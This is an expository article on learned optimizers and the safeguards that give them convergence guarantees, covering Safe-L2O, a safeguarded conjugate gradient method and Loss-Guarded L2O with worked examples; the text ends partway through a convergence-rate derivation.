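# Learned optimizers with safeguards and convergence guarantees

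## Learned optimizers and what a convergence guarantee promises

A learned optimizer solves optimization problems using an update rule obtained by training, whereas a classical optimizer uses a rule that a person designed and, usually, analysed. Solving an optimization problem means finding the input that makes a given function as small as possible, such as the weights that give a neural network its lowest training error or the cheapest schedule for a set of power stations. Most methods begin with a guess and improve it by repeated small changes, each chosen by the update rule. The field that trains such rules is known as learning to optimize, or L2O, and the function that an optimizer works on is called the optimizee.

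Learned optimizers are attractive because they can be fast. In *Learning to Optimize*, a survey and benchmark of the field, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe learned methods that recover sparse signals to a given accuracy in about a tenth of the iterations that standard algorithms need. They also report that learned optimizers typically fail on problems unlike those in training. A classical method may be slower, but it has a convergence theorem that covers every problem of a stated kind. One line of research tries to combine the speed of learned optimizers with such a theorem. The same difficulty arises for AI agents whose way of learning from experience was itself learned in training.

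### Gradient descent on a small quadratic

Gradient descent is the simplest of the classical methods. The gradient of a function f at a point x, written ∇f(x), is the list of its slopes in each coordinate, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − h ∇f(xₖ)

The step size h is a positive number. The function f(u, v) = ½(u² + 10v²) is a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0), and it curves ten times as sharply along v as along u. Its gradient is (u, 10v), so one step multiplies u by 1 − h and v by 1 − 10h. Two step sizes give the following results from the point (10, 1).

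| Step | Point with h = 0.1 | f | Point with h = 0.25 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | 55.0 | (10, 1) | 55.0 |
| 1 | (9, 0) | 40.5 | (7.5, −1.5) | 39.4 |
| 2 | (8.1, 0) | 32.8 | (5.63, 2.25) | 41.1 |
| 3 | (7.29, 0) | 26.6 | (4.22, −3.38) | 65.9 |

With h = 0.1 the point moves slowly along the long axis of the bowl and comes within 0.01 of the minimum after 66 steps. With h = 0.25 every step multiplies v by −1.5, so the point jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, farther out each time, and f eventually grows without limit. Yet after a single step f is lower with the larger step size, 39.4 against 40.5.

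### Smoothness, strong convexity and rates

Two numbers decide which step sizes are safe and how fast the safe ones work. A function is L-smooth if its curvature never exceeds L. Precisely, for all points x and y,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product and ‖·‖ the ordinary length of a vector. So f never climbs above its tangent plane by more than a parabola of curvature L. A function is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if the reverse inequality holds with μ in place of L, which means that f always rises above its tangent plane by at least a parabola. With μ = 0 the reverse inequality defines plain convexity. The bowl above has L = 10 and μ = 1, and the ratio L/μ, here 10, is its condition number κ.

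A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. For a convex function, every stationary point is a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so a stationary point may be a saddle or a poor local minimum, and a guarantee of convergence to one is weaker than in the convex case.

Guarantees of this kind have to cover whole classes of functions because, as Chewi (2026) explains in *Lectures on Optimization*, the best algorithm for any single function simply outputs its minimizer and is useless on other functions. The class also needs structure. Suppose we know only that f is defined on the unit cube in d dimensions and that, between any two points, its value changes by at most the largest change in any coordinate. A theorem in Chewi's notes shows that any deterministic algorithm that works by evaluating f then needs at least 10^d evaluations in the worst case, or 10²⁰ in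 20 dimensions, to come within 0.05 of the minimum.

Smoothness and strong convexity together bring the cost down dramatically. With h = 1/L, Chewi proves that

‖x_N − x*‖ ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^(N/2) ‖x₀ − x*‖

where x* is the minimizer. This is linear convergence: the error stays below a constant times a fixed factor, smaller than 1, raised to the number of steps. (Some proofs allow a polynomial in the step count in place of the constant.) Each further decimal digit of accuracy then costs the same number of steps. On the bowl this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 132 steps, twice what the method really takes. Chewi's sharper analysis uses h = 2/(L + μ) and gives a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. That is 9/11 here, and 35 steps suffice.

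The guaranteed rate is slower under weaker assumptions. For a function that is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, the gap in function value after N steps is at most L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2N), so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many steps. For a function that is only smooth, the theorem guarantees an approximate stationary point. It bounds the smallest gradient norm over N steps by a constant times 1/√N, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps.

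### Lyapunov functions

Most of these proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, or potential, which is a quantity computed from the method's current state that never increases from one step to the next. For gradient descent, f itself can serve as the Lyapunov function. Substituting the step y = x − h∇f(x) into the smoothness inequality gives f(y) ≤ f(x) − h(1 − Lh/2)‖∇f(x)‖². If h ≤ 1/L, the right-hand side is at most f(x) − (h/2)‖∇f(x)‖², so f decreases at every step unless the gradient is already zero. For h up to 2/L, f still cannot increase. On the bowl, 2/L is 0.2, which is why a step size of 0.1 worked and 0.25 did not.

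A better-chosen quantity also yields a rate. For smooth convex f and h ≤ 1/L, take

Vₖ = ‖xₖ − x*‖² + 2hk (f(xₖ) − f*)

with f* the minimum value. One gradient step cuts the squared distance to x* by at least 2h(f(xₖ₊₁) − f*), which is exactly the amount that the growing multiplier k adds to the second term. The function value does not rise either, so V never rises. At the start V is the squared distance to the solution, and after N steps it is at least 2hN times the remaining gap. Dividing gives the 1/N rate above.

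Bansal and Gupta (2017), in *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods*, derive a family of rates from weighted sums of this sort, with one term for the function value and one for the distance. As *Acceleration Methods* (2021) describes, this reduces the analysis of N iterations to the analysis of one. A computer can search for these functions. For a first-order method with fixed step sizes on smooth strongly convex functions, *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods* (2018) proves that a quadratic Lyapunov function establishing linear convergence exists if and only if a certain small semidefinite program has a solution. A semidefinite program is a convex problem over matrices that standard software can solve.

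### Fixed points and averaged operators

Many classical methods, including those for constrained problems, can also be described by an operator T, without reference to f. T maps points to points, and a fixed point of T is a point that T leaves unchanged. For gradient descent, T(x) = x − h∇f(x), and its fixed points are the stationary points of f. The distance ‖x − T(x)‖ is called the fixed-point residual, and for gradient descent it equals h‖∇f(x)‖. The residual is a natural quantity for a safeguard to monitor because a program can compute it without knowing the solution, and it is zero only at a fixed point.

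An operator is nonexpansive if it never moves two points further apart: ‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. This alone does not make repeated application converge. The map that sends every x to −x is nonexpansive and has the fixed point 0, but from 5 it goes to −5, back to 5, and so on for ever. An averaged operator repairs this by mixing in some of the current point. It has the form

T = (1 − a) Id + a Q

with Q nonexpansive, Id the operator that changes nothing, and a strictly between 0 and 1. Averaging the sign flip with a = ½ sends 5 straight to 0.

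Under the Krasnosel'skii–Mann theorem, repeatedly applying an averaged operator from any starting point converges to a fixed point, provided the operator has at least one. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases its safeguard on this form of the theorem. The theorem is named for papers by Mann in 1953 and Krasnosel'skii in 1955, though *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020) traces the modern statement to Browder in 1967. According to *Fast Krasnosel'skiĭ-Mann algorithm with a convergence rate of the fixed point iteration* (Boţ and Nguyen, 2022), Krasnosel'skii wanted to drop the older requirement that the operator be a contraction, meaning that it shrinks distances by a fixed factor.

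The theorem applies to gradient descent on a convex L-smooth function when the step size h is between 0 and 2/L. *Time-Varying Convex Optimization via Time-Varying Averaged Operators* (2017) states that the gradient step is then averaged with a = hL/2. On the bowl with h = 0.1, a = ½ and the operator Q multiplies u by 0.8 and v by −1, so it never moves two points farther apart. At h = 0.25 the gradient step multiplies v by −1.5, and the theorem no longer applies. The function must be convex because a gradient step pushes neighbouring points apart where f curves downward. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

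### How training produces an update rule

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, took the gradient step and put a neural network where the hand-written formula had been:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

Here θ is the point that the optimizer moves, g is the network's output, and φ stands for the network's own parameters. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries an internal memory from step to step, with two layers of 20 units. It handled each coordinate of θ separately, using the same weights but a separate memory for each, so a small network could optimize problems with many thousands of parameters.

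The outer process that sets φ is meta-training. It minimizes

ℒ(φ) = E_f [ w₁f(θ₁) + w₂f(θ₂) + … + w_T f(θ_T) ]

where E_f is the average over functions f from a chosen distribution, T is the number of steps, and the w's are weights. In outline, a computer draws a function, runs the optimizer on it for T steps with the current φ, adds up the function values, and differentiates that sum with respect to φ through the whole chain of steps, which is why people speak of an unrolled loss. Then it adjusts φ and draws again. Andrychowicz and colleagues set every weight to 1, since a loss that counts only the last step gives training almost no signal about the earlier ones. The optimizer that adjusted φ was Adam, a hand-designed one.

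Their simplest test used functions f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², with the entries of the 10 × 10 matrix W and the vector y drawn at random. Each run lasted 100 steps, and they trained the LSTM by differentiating through 20 steps at a time. On new functions drawn the same way, the LSTM clearly beat four standard optimizers, each with its learning rate tuned. It also beat them at training a small network with one hidden layer to classify handwritten digits, and it kept its lead when the run was extended to 200 steps. Doubling the width of the digit network or adding a second hidden layer did not hurt its performance, but the learned optimizer stopped working when they changed the network's activation function, the nonlinear formula inside each unit, from a sigmoid to a ReLU.

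The number of steps in the unrolled loss is a second weak spot. If the table above were a meta-training run with the step size as the only learnable parameter, minimizing the loss over one step would select h = 0.25, which diverges, while minimizing it over two steps would select h = 0.1. With an LSTM, nobody can tell by inspection how many steps are enough. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss under the 2016 optimizer rises dramatically on runs much longer than 200 steps, and later learned optimizers often reach a plateau on long runs. Unrolling for more steps during training could help, but long unrolls exhaust memory and make the gradients explode or vanish, which is why Chen and colleagues call the choice a dilemma. Most LSTM-based methods therefore split training into pieces of about 20 steps.

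The survey calls rules like this one model-free because their form isn't based on any known algorithm. Such a rule has to learn operations like projection onto a constraint set, or a decaying step size, from many examples. Model-based rules start from an existing algorithm and make some of its parts trainable, as learned ISTA does with the matrices of a classical sparse-recovery method. They have fewer parameters and a smaller space of possible rules, but they don't necessarily keep the original algorithm's convergence guarantee. In the survey's comparison, unrolled algorithms with trainable parts have a guarantee only sometimes.

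### Why the old proofs stop at a neural update

The descent argument shows where the trouble lies. For an arbitrary update d, smoothness gives

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), d⟩ + (L/2)‖d‖²

and f is sure not to rise if ⟨∇f(x), d⟩ ≤ −(L/2)‖d‖². In words, the update has to point downhill and must not be too long for the curvature. When d = −h∇f(x) the condition collapses to h ≤ 2/L, which one can check once, on paper, for every function in the class. When d is the output of an LSTM there is nothing to collapse. The condition may hold at every point that meta-training visited and fail at the next one.

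The fixed-point proof fails for different reasons. The Krasnosel'skii–Mann theorem concerns one operator that depends only on the current point. An LSTM's output also depends on its memory, so the same point can lead to different steps at different times. A solution also doesn't have to be a fixed point. The gradient is zero at a minimum, but a network with bias terms and a nonempty memory can still produce a nonzero step that moves the iterate away.

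Andrychowicz's random quadratics are all smooth and, with probability one, strongly convex, so gradient descent with a suitable step size has a proven linear rate on every one. The LSTM is much faster on average, but no theorem rules out divergence on the next one drawn. The lack of a proof is not evidence that it diverges. Heaton and colleagues point out that a good learned optimizer may let its iterates get worse for a few steps and still finish ahead, so a rule can violate the descent condition and be the better choice.

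### Four promises

People who say an optimizer "converges" or "is safe" may mean any of four things. The weakest is that the iterates stay bounded. The sign flip meets this condition without solving anything, and so does a method that never moves.

Eventual convergence is a stronger guarantee. It means that the distance to the solution set tends to zero as the number of steps grows. The Krasnosel'skii–Mann theorem gives this guarantee, as does the theorem that Heaton and colleagues prove for their safeguarded method. It is weaker in practice than it sounds because it concerns only the limit. *Learning to accelerate Krasnosel'skii-Mann fixed-point iterations with guarantees* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) gives the example of a sequence that equals its starting value divided by t at step t. This sequence satisfies the paper's definition of convergence, yet it needs a million steps to cut the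 error by a factor of a million. Slower sequences satisfy the definition too, and a method may behave arbitrarily for the first billion steps and still converge.

A known rate closes that gap. The guarantee of 132 steps on the bowl holds for every function with the same L and μ from the same starting distance, so a user can plan for that many steps. The bound is pessimistic because it has to cover the worst function in the class. Martin and Belgioioso note that practical problems rarely look like the adversarial cases for which worst-case bounds are tight. Their example is a controller that repeatedly solves nearly the same problem as its measurements change.

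Meta-training optimizes for good performance on typical problems, which implies none of the other three. This performance is an average over a chosen distribution of problems, estimated from a finite sample over a fixed number of steps, and it gives no information about kinds of problem missing from the sample. The ReLU failure occurred on such a problem. Chen and colleagues observe that people normally describe a classical optimizer by the mathematical form of the problems it solves, whereas training shapes a learned optimizer to the data as well.

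The aim is to combine good typical performance with at least one of the others. Martin and Belgioioso state this as a constrained problem, which is to find the update rule with the best average performance among the rules that provably converge. There are several ways to satisfy that constraint. Heaton and colleagues test each learned step and take a classical step, the fallback, when the test fails. In neural network training, where no convex theory applies, a guard can instead compare the losses after a learned step and a classical step and keep the step with the lower loss. A designer can also fix the form of the update and train only some of its parts, as in learned ISTA. Martin and Belgioioso always keep the classical step and add a learned correction whose total size over all steps is finite. When only the step sizes are learned, a semidefinite program can compute a worst-case bound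 for the finished method. When a worst-case guarantee is too demanding, statistical methods can bound the probability that the optimizer performs badly on a new problem from its training distribution.

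## Safe-L2O: testing each learned step and falling back to a classical one

Safe-L2O, designed by Heaton and colleagues for convex problems, tests every step of a learned optimizer without changing the optimizer itself. It needs a trained update rule and a classical method whose step is an averaged operator T whose fixed points are the solutions. Their October 2020 preprint lists a suitable T for nine classical methods, from gradient descent to schemes that split a constrained problem into simpler pieces. The learned rule can be any function that maps one point to another. In their simplest example, it is gradient descent with a trained step size, which may be far larger than the theory of gradient descent allows.

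### One pass through the loop

The user picks a starting point x₁ and a factor α between 0 and 1. The program sets the reference value μ₁ to the initial fixed-point residual, ‖x₁ − T(x₁)‖. Pass k of the loop then goes as follows.

1. The learned rule takes xₖ and proposes a new point yₖ, using the parameters that training produced for step k.
2. The program applies the classical operator to the proposal and checks whether ‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖ ≤ αμₖ.
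3. If the inequality holds, the proposal becomes the next point: xₖ₊₁ = yₖ.
4. If it fails, the program discards yₖ and takes the classical step from the old point: xₖ₊₁ = T(xₖ).
5. A fixed formula, the schedule, gives the next reference value μₖ₊₁.

The test compares the proposal's residual with a summary of earlier residuals. It does not compare yₖ with T(xₖ), the point the classical method would have reached, so a proposal can pass even when the classical step would have been much better.

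Each test requires one application of T. If the proposal passes, T(yₖ) is also the fallback step from the new point, so it is ready if the next proposal fails. If the proposal fails, T(yₖ) is discarded. On the sparse-recovery problems below, which use a matrix A with 250 rows and 500 columns, the test adds roughly half to the arithmetic of an iteration. A step of the learned method ALISTA multiplies a vector once by A and once by a second matrix of the same size, about 250,000 multiplications in all. The test needs a product with A, which the next learned step can reuse, and a product with the transpose of A, which it cannot. Heaton and colleagues list comparable computation per iteration among their requirements for a practical safeguard, but they plot error against the number of iterations, so their graphs do not show this overhead.

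### The reference value and why it trails

The preprint offers five schedules for updating the reference μₖ. Each one changes μₖ only after a step whose new point has a residual r of at most αμₖ.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the schedules can differ. Take f(x) = x²/2 and T(x) = x/2, which is a gradient step of size ½, so that the residual at x is |x|/2. Start from 8 with α = 0.9. The first reference value is 4, and a proposal passes if its residual is at most 3.6. Suppose the learned rule first proposes 1. The residual there is 0.5, so the program accepts it. The schedules now give these reference values:

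| Schedule | New reference after a good residual r | Reference after the first step | Largest size of second proposal that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric sequence, factor 0.9 | 0.9μₖ | 3.6 | 6.48 |
| Recent term | r | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic average | mean of the good residuals so far | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exponential moving average, weight 0.25 | 0.25r + 0.75μₖ | 3.125 | 5.625 |
| Recent maximum | largest of the last m good residuals | 0.5 | 0.9 |

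Suppose the second proposal is −6, with a residual of 3. Under the recent-term rule, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the program rejects the proposal and moves to T(1) = 0.5. Under the geometric rule, the threshold is 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, so the program accepts −6, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 18. The classical step would have cut the loss to 0.125. Under the moving-average rule, the program narrowly rejects −6.

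A designer may still prefer a lenient schedule, since temporary setbacks can lead to a better result by the end of a run. Heaton and colleagues conclude that the reference should trail behind the iterates and require progress only on average. If it follows too closely, it blocks steps that cause temporary setbacks but make the learned rule fast. If it trails too far behind, the iterates may swing back and forth and converge slowly. Heaton and colleagues suggest training the learned rule without the safeguard and then comparing schedules on separate validation problems. In the version published in 2023, they call the moving average the most practical choice.

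### Why the iterates converge

The theorem in the preprint makes two assumptions. The first is that the problem has a solution, the classical operator T is averaged, its fixed points are exactly the solutions, and the residual ‖x − T(x)‖ is coercive, meaning it grows without limit as ‖x‖ does. The second is that the schedule makes the reference value tend to zero if proposals pass the test infinitely often. Heaton and colleagues prove that all five schedules have this property.

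Under these assumptions, the distance from xₖ to the solution set tends to zero, whatever steps the learned rule produces.

Suppose first that only finitely many proposals pass the test. Every step after the last pass is classical, and the Krasnosel'skii–Mann theorem applies to those steps because it allows any starting point.

Now suppose that proposals are accepted infinitely often, so the reference tends to zero. By coercivity, there is a radius R such that every point with a residual of at most 1 lies within R of the origin. Once the reference is below 1, every accepted proposal lands inside that ball. Between accepted proposals, the program takes classical steps, which apply an averaged operator and so never move a point farther from any of the operator's fixed points. The iterates therefore stay in a bounded region.

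For any small distance ε, the residual has a positive minimum on the part of the region at least ε away from every solution, because it is continuous and is zero only at solutions. Once the reference drops below that minimum, every accepted proposal must lie within ε of a solution. The classical steps that follow cannot increase the distance to the solution set, so all iterates from then on stay within ε of it. Since ε was arbitrary, the distance tends to zero.

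The argument does not depend on how the learned rule works or how it was trained, so the theorem holds even for a network with random weights. The argument does require convexity, because the gradient step may not be an averaged operator without it.

### No rate, and an awkward assumption

The theorem guarantees that the safeguarded method eventually converges, even with a bad learned rule, but not that it is as fast as the fallback alone, because the schedules permit very slow progress. In the example, suppose a learned rule always proposes the worst point that passes the geometric test. The distance from the solution after n steps is 8 × 0.9ⁿ, so the method needs 64 steps to come within 0.01, while the classical method alone needs 10.

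The settings in the experiments are even more permissive. Heaton and colleagues used α = 0.99, mostly with a moving average of weight θ = 0.25. A good step then multiplies the reference by at most 1 − θ(1 − α), or 0.9975. (The preprint prints this factor as θ(1 − α), which would be 0.0025, but the slip does not affect the conclusion.) If every proposal only just passes, a tenfold reduction takes about 920 good steps. The arithmetic average can shrink even more slowly. Its proof relies on the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … growing without limit, but the series grows very slowly, and with α = 0.99 the reference could take on the order of 10³⁰ good steps to halve. These are worst cases, and a well-trained rule produces much smaller residuals, which make the averages fall faster.

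Coercivity is hard to interpret because it constrains the residual far from any solution, where users don't intend the iterates to go. For gradient descent, it requires the gradient to become arbitrarily large. A function that is quadratic near its minimum and linear farther out violates the condition, though gradient descent can still minimize it easily.

It also fails on the main test problem in the preprint. This is the LASSO, which recovers a vector x with few nonzero entries from measurements d by minimizing

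½‖Ax − d‖² + τ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and τ is a small positive weight. The classical method here is ISTA, which takes a gradient step on the first term and then moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount. When A has fewer rows than columns, there are directions v with Av = 0. Moving x along such a direction leaves the gradient of the first term unchanged, so however far out x goes, one ISTA step moves it by a bounded amount.

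Heaton and colleagues acknowledge that coercivity does not always hold and offer two remedies. One is to add a term (ε/2)‖x‖² to the function, which restores coercivity for gradient descent but slightly changes the problem. The other is to require only that the residual stay above some positive number far from the origin, a weaker condition under which the theorem still holds. The LASSO satisfies this weaker condition because its solutions lie in a bounded region and the ISTA operator is piecewise linear.

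### What changed in the published version

The version that Heaton and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2023 removes coercivity altogether by changing the test. A proposal now passes if

‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖ + β‖yₖ − xₖ‖ ≤ αμₖ

with β a positive constant, so a long jump counts against a proposal. An accepted step can be no longer than αμₖ/β. The new theorem also requires each accepted step to shrink the reference by at least a fixed factor ζ below 1. The lengths of all accepted steps then add up to at most αμ₁/(β(1 − ζ)), and since classical steps never lead away from a solution, the iterates cannot escape to infinity.

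The finite total also gives a stronger conclusion. The published theorem proves that the iterates always converge to a single solution. The preprint's theorem proves this only if the sequence has just one cluster point, meaning a point that the iterates come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Otherwise, when a problem has many solutions, the iterates might keep drifting along the solution set. The published paper keeps three of the schedules and drops the arithmetic average and the recent maximum, which do not shrink the reference by a fixed factor at every accepted step.

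Two smaller changes affect how the method behaves. The first reference value now depends on the first proposal,

μ₁ = (‖y₁ − T(y₁)‖ + β‖y₁ − x₁‖)/α

so the first proposal always passes. In the example above, with β = 0.01, the proposal of 1 gives a first reference of 0.63. Both the geometric and the recent-term rule then lower it to 0.57, for a threshold of 0.513. The second proposal of −6 scores 3.07, and both rules now reject it. The improvement depends on a sensible first proposal, however. If the learned rule had begun with 1000, the program would have accepted it and started with a reference of about 567, and many more wild proposals could have followed.

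The published version also lets only an accepted proposal lower the reference, whereas in the preprint a classical step can lower it too, if it reaches a point with a small enough residual. Suppose that after the proposal of 1, the program rejects a million proposals in a row. It halves x each time, until x is practically zero, while the reference stays at 0.57. If the learned rule then proposes 0.9, the proposal scores 0.459, which is under the threshold, so the program accepts it and the error jumps back to 0.9. This is consistent with the theorem, because every such jump lowers the reference, so later jumps have to be smaller. In practice the program would have stopped earlier, since the published loop ends when two successive points are closer than a chosen tolerance. But the example shows why these assumptions alone can't give a bound on the error after a given number of steps.

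Heaton and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any positive β, however small. They set β = 0 in their experiments and state that the iterates approach the solution set even then. As β shrinks toward 0, the bound on the total length of the accepted steps grows without limit. For this bound to be useful, β must be large enough to reject some long jumps, including good ones.

### How the safeguard performed

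Heaton and colleagues ran four experiments for the preprint. In each, they trained a learned optimizer on problems from one distribution, the "seen" data, and also tested it on a different, "unseen" distribution. The learned optimizers are trainable versions of classical methods. ALISTA and its relative LISTA-CP are based on ISTA, and the ADMM experiment uses a trainable version of linearized ADMM, which splits a problem into two easier parts and coordinates them with an extra variable. Nonnegative least squares is least squares with no negative entries allowed in x, and its fallback is a gradient step followed by setting negative entries to zero.

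| Experiment | Size of A | Seen data | Unseen data | Safeguard on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALISTA on LASSO | 250 × 500 | 10% of signal entries nonzero, values from N(0, 1) | 20% nonzero, values from N(0, 2) | active only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
| Linearized ADMM on sparse coding | 250 × 500 | same signals, with sparse noise | same shift, in both signal and noise | about 50% of problems at step 3, none at step 7 |
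| LISTA-CP on image denoising | 256 × 512 | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 30 on a 0–255 scale | salt-and-pepper noise, density 70% | intermittent after step 2 |
| Nonnegative least squares | 500 × 250 | positive part of N(0, 1) | positive part of N(5, 5) | never active |

The synthetic experiments on LASSO and nonnegative least squares used 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems. The denoising experiment used 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 200 photographs for training and a single picture of peppers, cut into 1,024 patches, for testing.

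The preprint reports that, on seen data, ALISTA, LISTA-CP and the nonnegative least-squares method were several orders of magnitude faster than their classical counterparts. The published paper gives a more cautious figure of at least one order of magnitude for each scheme, and adds that the safeguard was never triggered on seen data. The guarded and unguarded methods were therefore identical there, and the safeguard added no iterations.

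On unseen data, the first three learned methods diverged without the guard and converged with it. The guard intervened very few times. On the LASSO problems, it replaced proposals at only three steps, which supports the idea that a learned rule can fail at a few identifiable steps and remain useful at the others.

The nonnegative least-squares result is weak evidence for the safeguard because the safeguard was never needed. The problem has more equations than unknowns and A stays the same, so training can find a matrix that nearly solves it directly for any measurements. A shift in the signals therefore has little effect. The published paper replaces this experiment with one on AdaLISTA, a learned method that takes A as an input and so must handle a changing matrix. In that experiment, A is 50 × 70, its columns are shuffled for each problem, and the signals have six nonzero entries. On the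 unseen data, the safeguard fired intermittently after step 7.

The published figures for linearized ADMM also differ from the preprint's. In the published version, the safeguard fired on about 10% of problems at step 4 and 30% at step 5. Both versions report the same α and the same schedule, a moving average with weight 0.75, and neither explains the difference. The firing rate apparently depends on details of the training run.

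The experiments cover only the easy case of the convergence proof, in which learned proposals pass the safeguard finitely many times. Each learned rule covers a fixed number of steps, 20 for denoising, and after that the program takes only classical steps. ISTA would converge from wherever the learned rule left off, even without the safeguard. The safeguard gave ISTA a better starting point by preventing the learned steps from throwing the iterate far away. The hard case, in which proposals can pass infinitely often, matters for a learned rule that reuses the same parameters at every step and can run forever, such as a recurrent network, but the experiments don't include such a run.

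### Checking the input as well as the output

Safe-L2O judges a proposed step by the point it leads to, regardless of whether the current problem resembles those used in training. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki, 2026) adds this kind of check to a family of classical methods for smooth functions, which need not be convex.

A conjugate gradient method moves along a direction that mixes the current gradient gₖ with the previous direction:

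dₖ = −gₖ + bₖdₖ₋₁

A separate procedure, the line search, then decides how far to go. The number bₖ controls how much of the old direction is kept. If bₖ is close to zero, the method behaves like gradient descent and tends to zigzag across narrow valleys, and if it is too large, the direction may point uphill. Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki take six well-known formulas for bₖ and use each as the default. A small neural network may suggest a value only when the formula breaks down or when progress has stalled, meaning that the function value and the length of the gradient have both hardly changed over the last several steps. A second network can suggest a longer fallback step when the line search fails.

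The networks are extreme learning machines, a simple type with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. During the run, the program fits only the output weights, by least squares, using coefficients that the classical formula has already produced. It does no meta-training on a collection of problems, so it is not a learned optimizer in the usual sense, but the same kind of safeguard could be applied to one.

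The coefficient network receives twelve numbers that describe the current state, such as the ratio of the last two gradient lengths and the cosines of the angles between recent directions. The number of inputs doesn't depend on how many variables the problem has. Before using the network's output, the program measures how many standard deviations each input lies from its average in the training archive and uses the largest as a score. If the score exceeds a limit based on the scores of the archived examples, the program ignores the network. It keeps the classical direction if that was usable. If not, it tries recent coefficients, then a fixed safe value, and finally plain gradient descent. This check takes little computation, but it examines one input at a time, so it would miss an unfamiliar combination of individually ordinary values.

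The guarantee does not rely on the screen. Every direction also has to satisfy two deterministic conditions:

⟨gₖ, dₖ⟩ ≤ −δ‖gₖ‖² and ‖dₖ‖ ≤ κ‖gₖ‖

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and κ is at least 1. The direction must point downhill by a definite amount, and it must not be too long. For a given gradient and previous direction, these conditions confine bₖ to an interval, which always contains zero because −gₖ satisfies both. If a proposed value falls outside the interval, the final check replaces it with the nearest value inside.

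Suppose gₖ = (1, 0), dₖ₋₁ = (2, 1), δ = 0.1 and κ = 10. The interval then runs from about −4.07 to 0.45. A proposal of 3 would give the uphill direction (5, 3), so the check changes 3 to 0.45. The direction becomes (−0.1, 0.45), which just satisfies the descent condition. Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki prove that the check produces a direction satisfying this condition for every finite proposal, and that the cosine of the angle between that direction and the negative gradient is at least δ/κ. Proofs that the gradient tends to zero commonly combine a bound of this kind with the requirement that the line search finds suitable step lengths.

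Safe-L2O lets the learned rule choose the whole step and allows temporary setbacks, whereas Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki use the network only rarely, to choose one number, and require a downhill direction each time. Their gains are correspondingly modest. On 480 problems from CUTEst, a standard collection of optimization test problems, all six assisted methods were more robust than their classical originals and needed broadly similar numbers of function and gradient evaluations, but they took longer to run. The extra running time matters less when each evaluation is slow, and in an example that recovers a material's conductivity from a physical model, the assisted approach showed potential savings in both evaluations and computing time.

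## Loss-Guarded L2O: choosing the step with the lower loss when training neural networks

Safe-L2O's convergence theorem covers only convex problems, so it does not apply to neural networks. The residual test is also less informative for neural networks, because the gradient, and so the residual, can be very small where the loss is very high. For example, if an optimizer moves the weights so far that all the sigmoid units in a layer saturate, the loss surface becomes nearly flat and the test may accept the bad step.

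*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Prémont-Schwarz, Vítků and Feyereisl, 2022) introduces Loss-Guarded L2O, which runs a learned optimizer and a classical one from the same point and keeps whichever result has the lower loss.

### Two proposals and one comparison

In the basic version, step k starts from the optimizee's current weights xₖ and the gradient of the loss F there.

1. The learned optimizer uses the gradient to propose new weights yₖ.
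2. Gradient descent proposes zₖ = xₖ − λ∇F(xₖ), where λ is its learning rate.
3. If F(yₖ) < F(zₖ), the next point is yₖ. Otherwise it is zₖ.

Loss-Guarded L2O updates every weight using the proposal with the lower loss, so it never mixes the two proposals. Users don't need to choose a reference value or schedule for the guard.

The quadratic loss ½(u² + 10v²) illustrates the comparison. Suppose the "learned" rule is gradient descent with a step size of 0.25, which diverges when used alone, and the fallback is gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The first three steps from (10, 1) are as follows.

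| Step | Learned proposal | Its loss | Fallback proposal | Its loss | Guard keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.5, −1.5) | 39.4 | (9, 0) | 40.5 | learned |
| 2 | (5.63, 2.25) | 41.1 | (6.75, 0) | 22.8 | fallback |
| 3 | (5.06, 0) | 12.8 | (6.08, 0) | 18.5 | learned |

The fallback step removes the error along v, which the learned rule would have amplified. After that, the learned rule gives the lower loss in every comparison, and the point comes within 0.01 of the minimum after 25 steps, compared with 66 for the fallback alone.

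### A rate from the descent argument

Safe-L2O's theorem gives no convergence rate, but the loss guard has one with a short proof. The proof assumes that F is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex. Let E(x) = F(x) − F* be the excess loss, and let λ = a/L with a between 0 and 2.

Smoothness bounds the loss after the fallback step:

F(zₖ) ≤ F(xₖ) − (a/L)(1 − a/2)‖∇F(xₖ)‖²

The guard never keeps a point with a higher loss than zₖ, so the same bound holds for F(xₖ₊₁). The proof uses nothing else about the learned optimizer. The proof already shows that the excess loss is a Lyapunov function.

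For a rate, the gradient must be long whenever the excess loss is large. By strong convexity, F(y) is at least F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖². The smallest value of F(y) is F*, and the smallest value of the bound, at y = x − ∇F(x)/μ, is F(x) − ‖∇F(x)‖²/(2μ). Hence ‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μE(x), which is known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Substituting it into the first bound gives

E(xₖ₊₁) ≤ [1 − (μ/L) a(2 − a)] E(xₖ)

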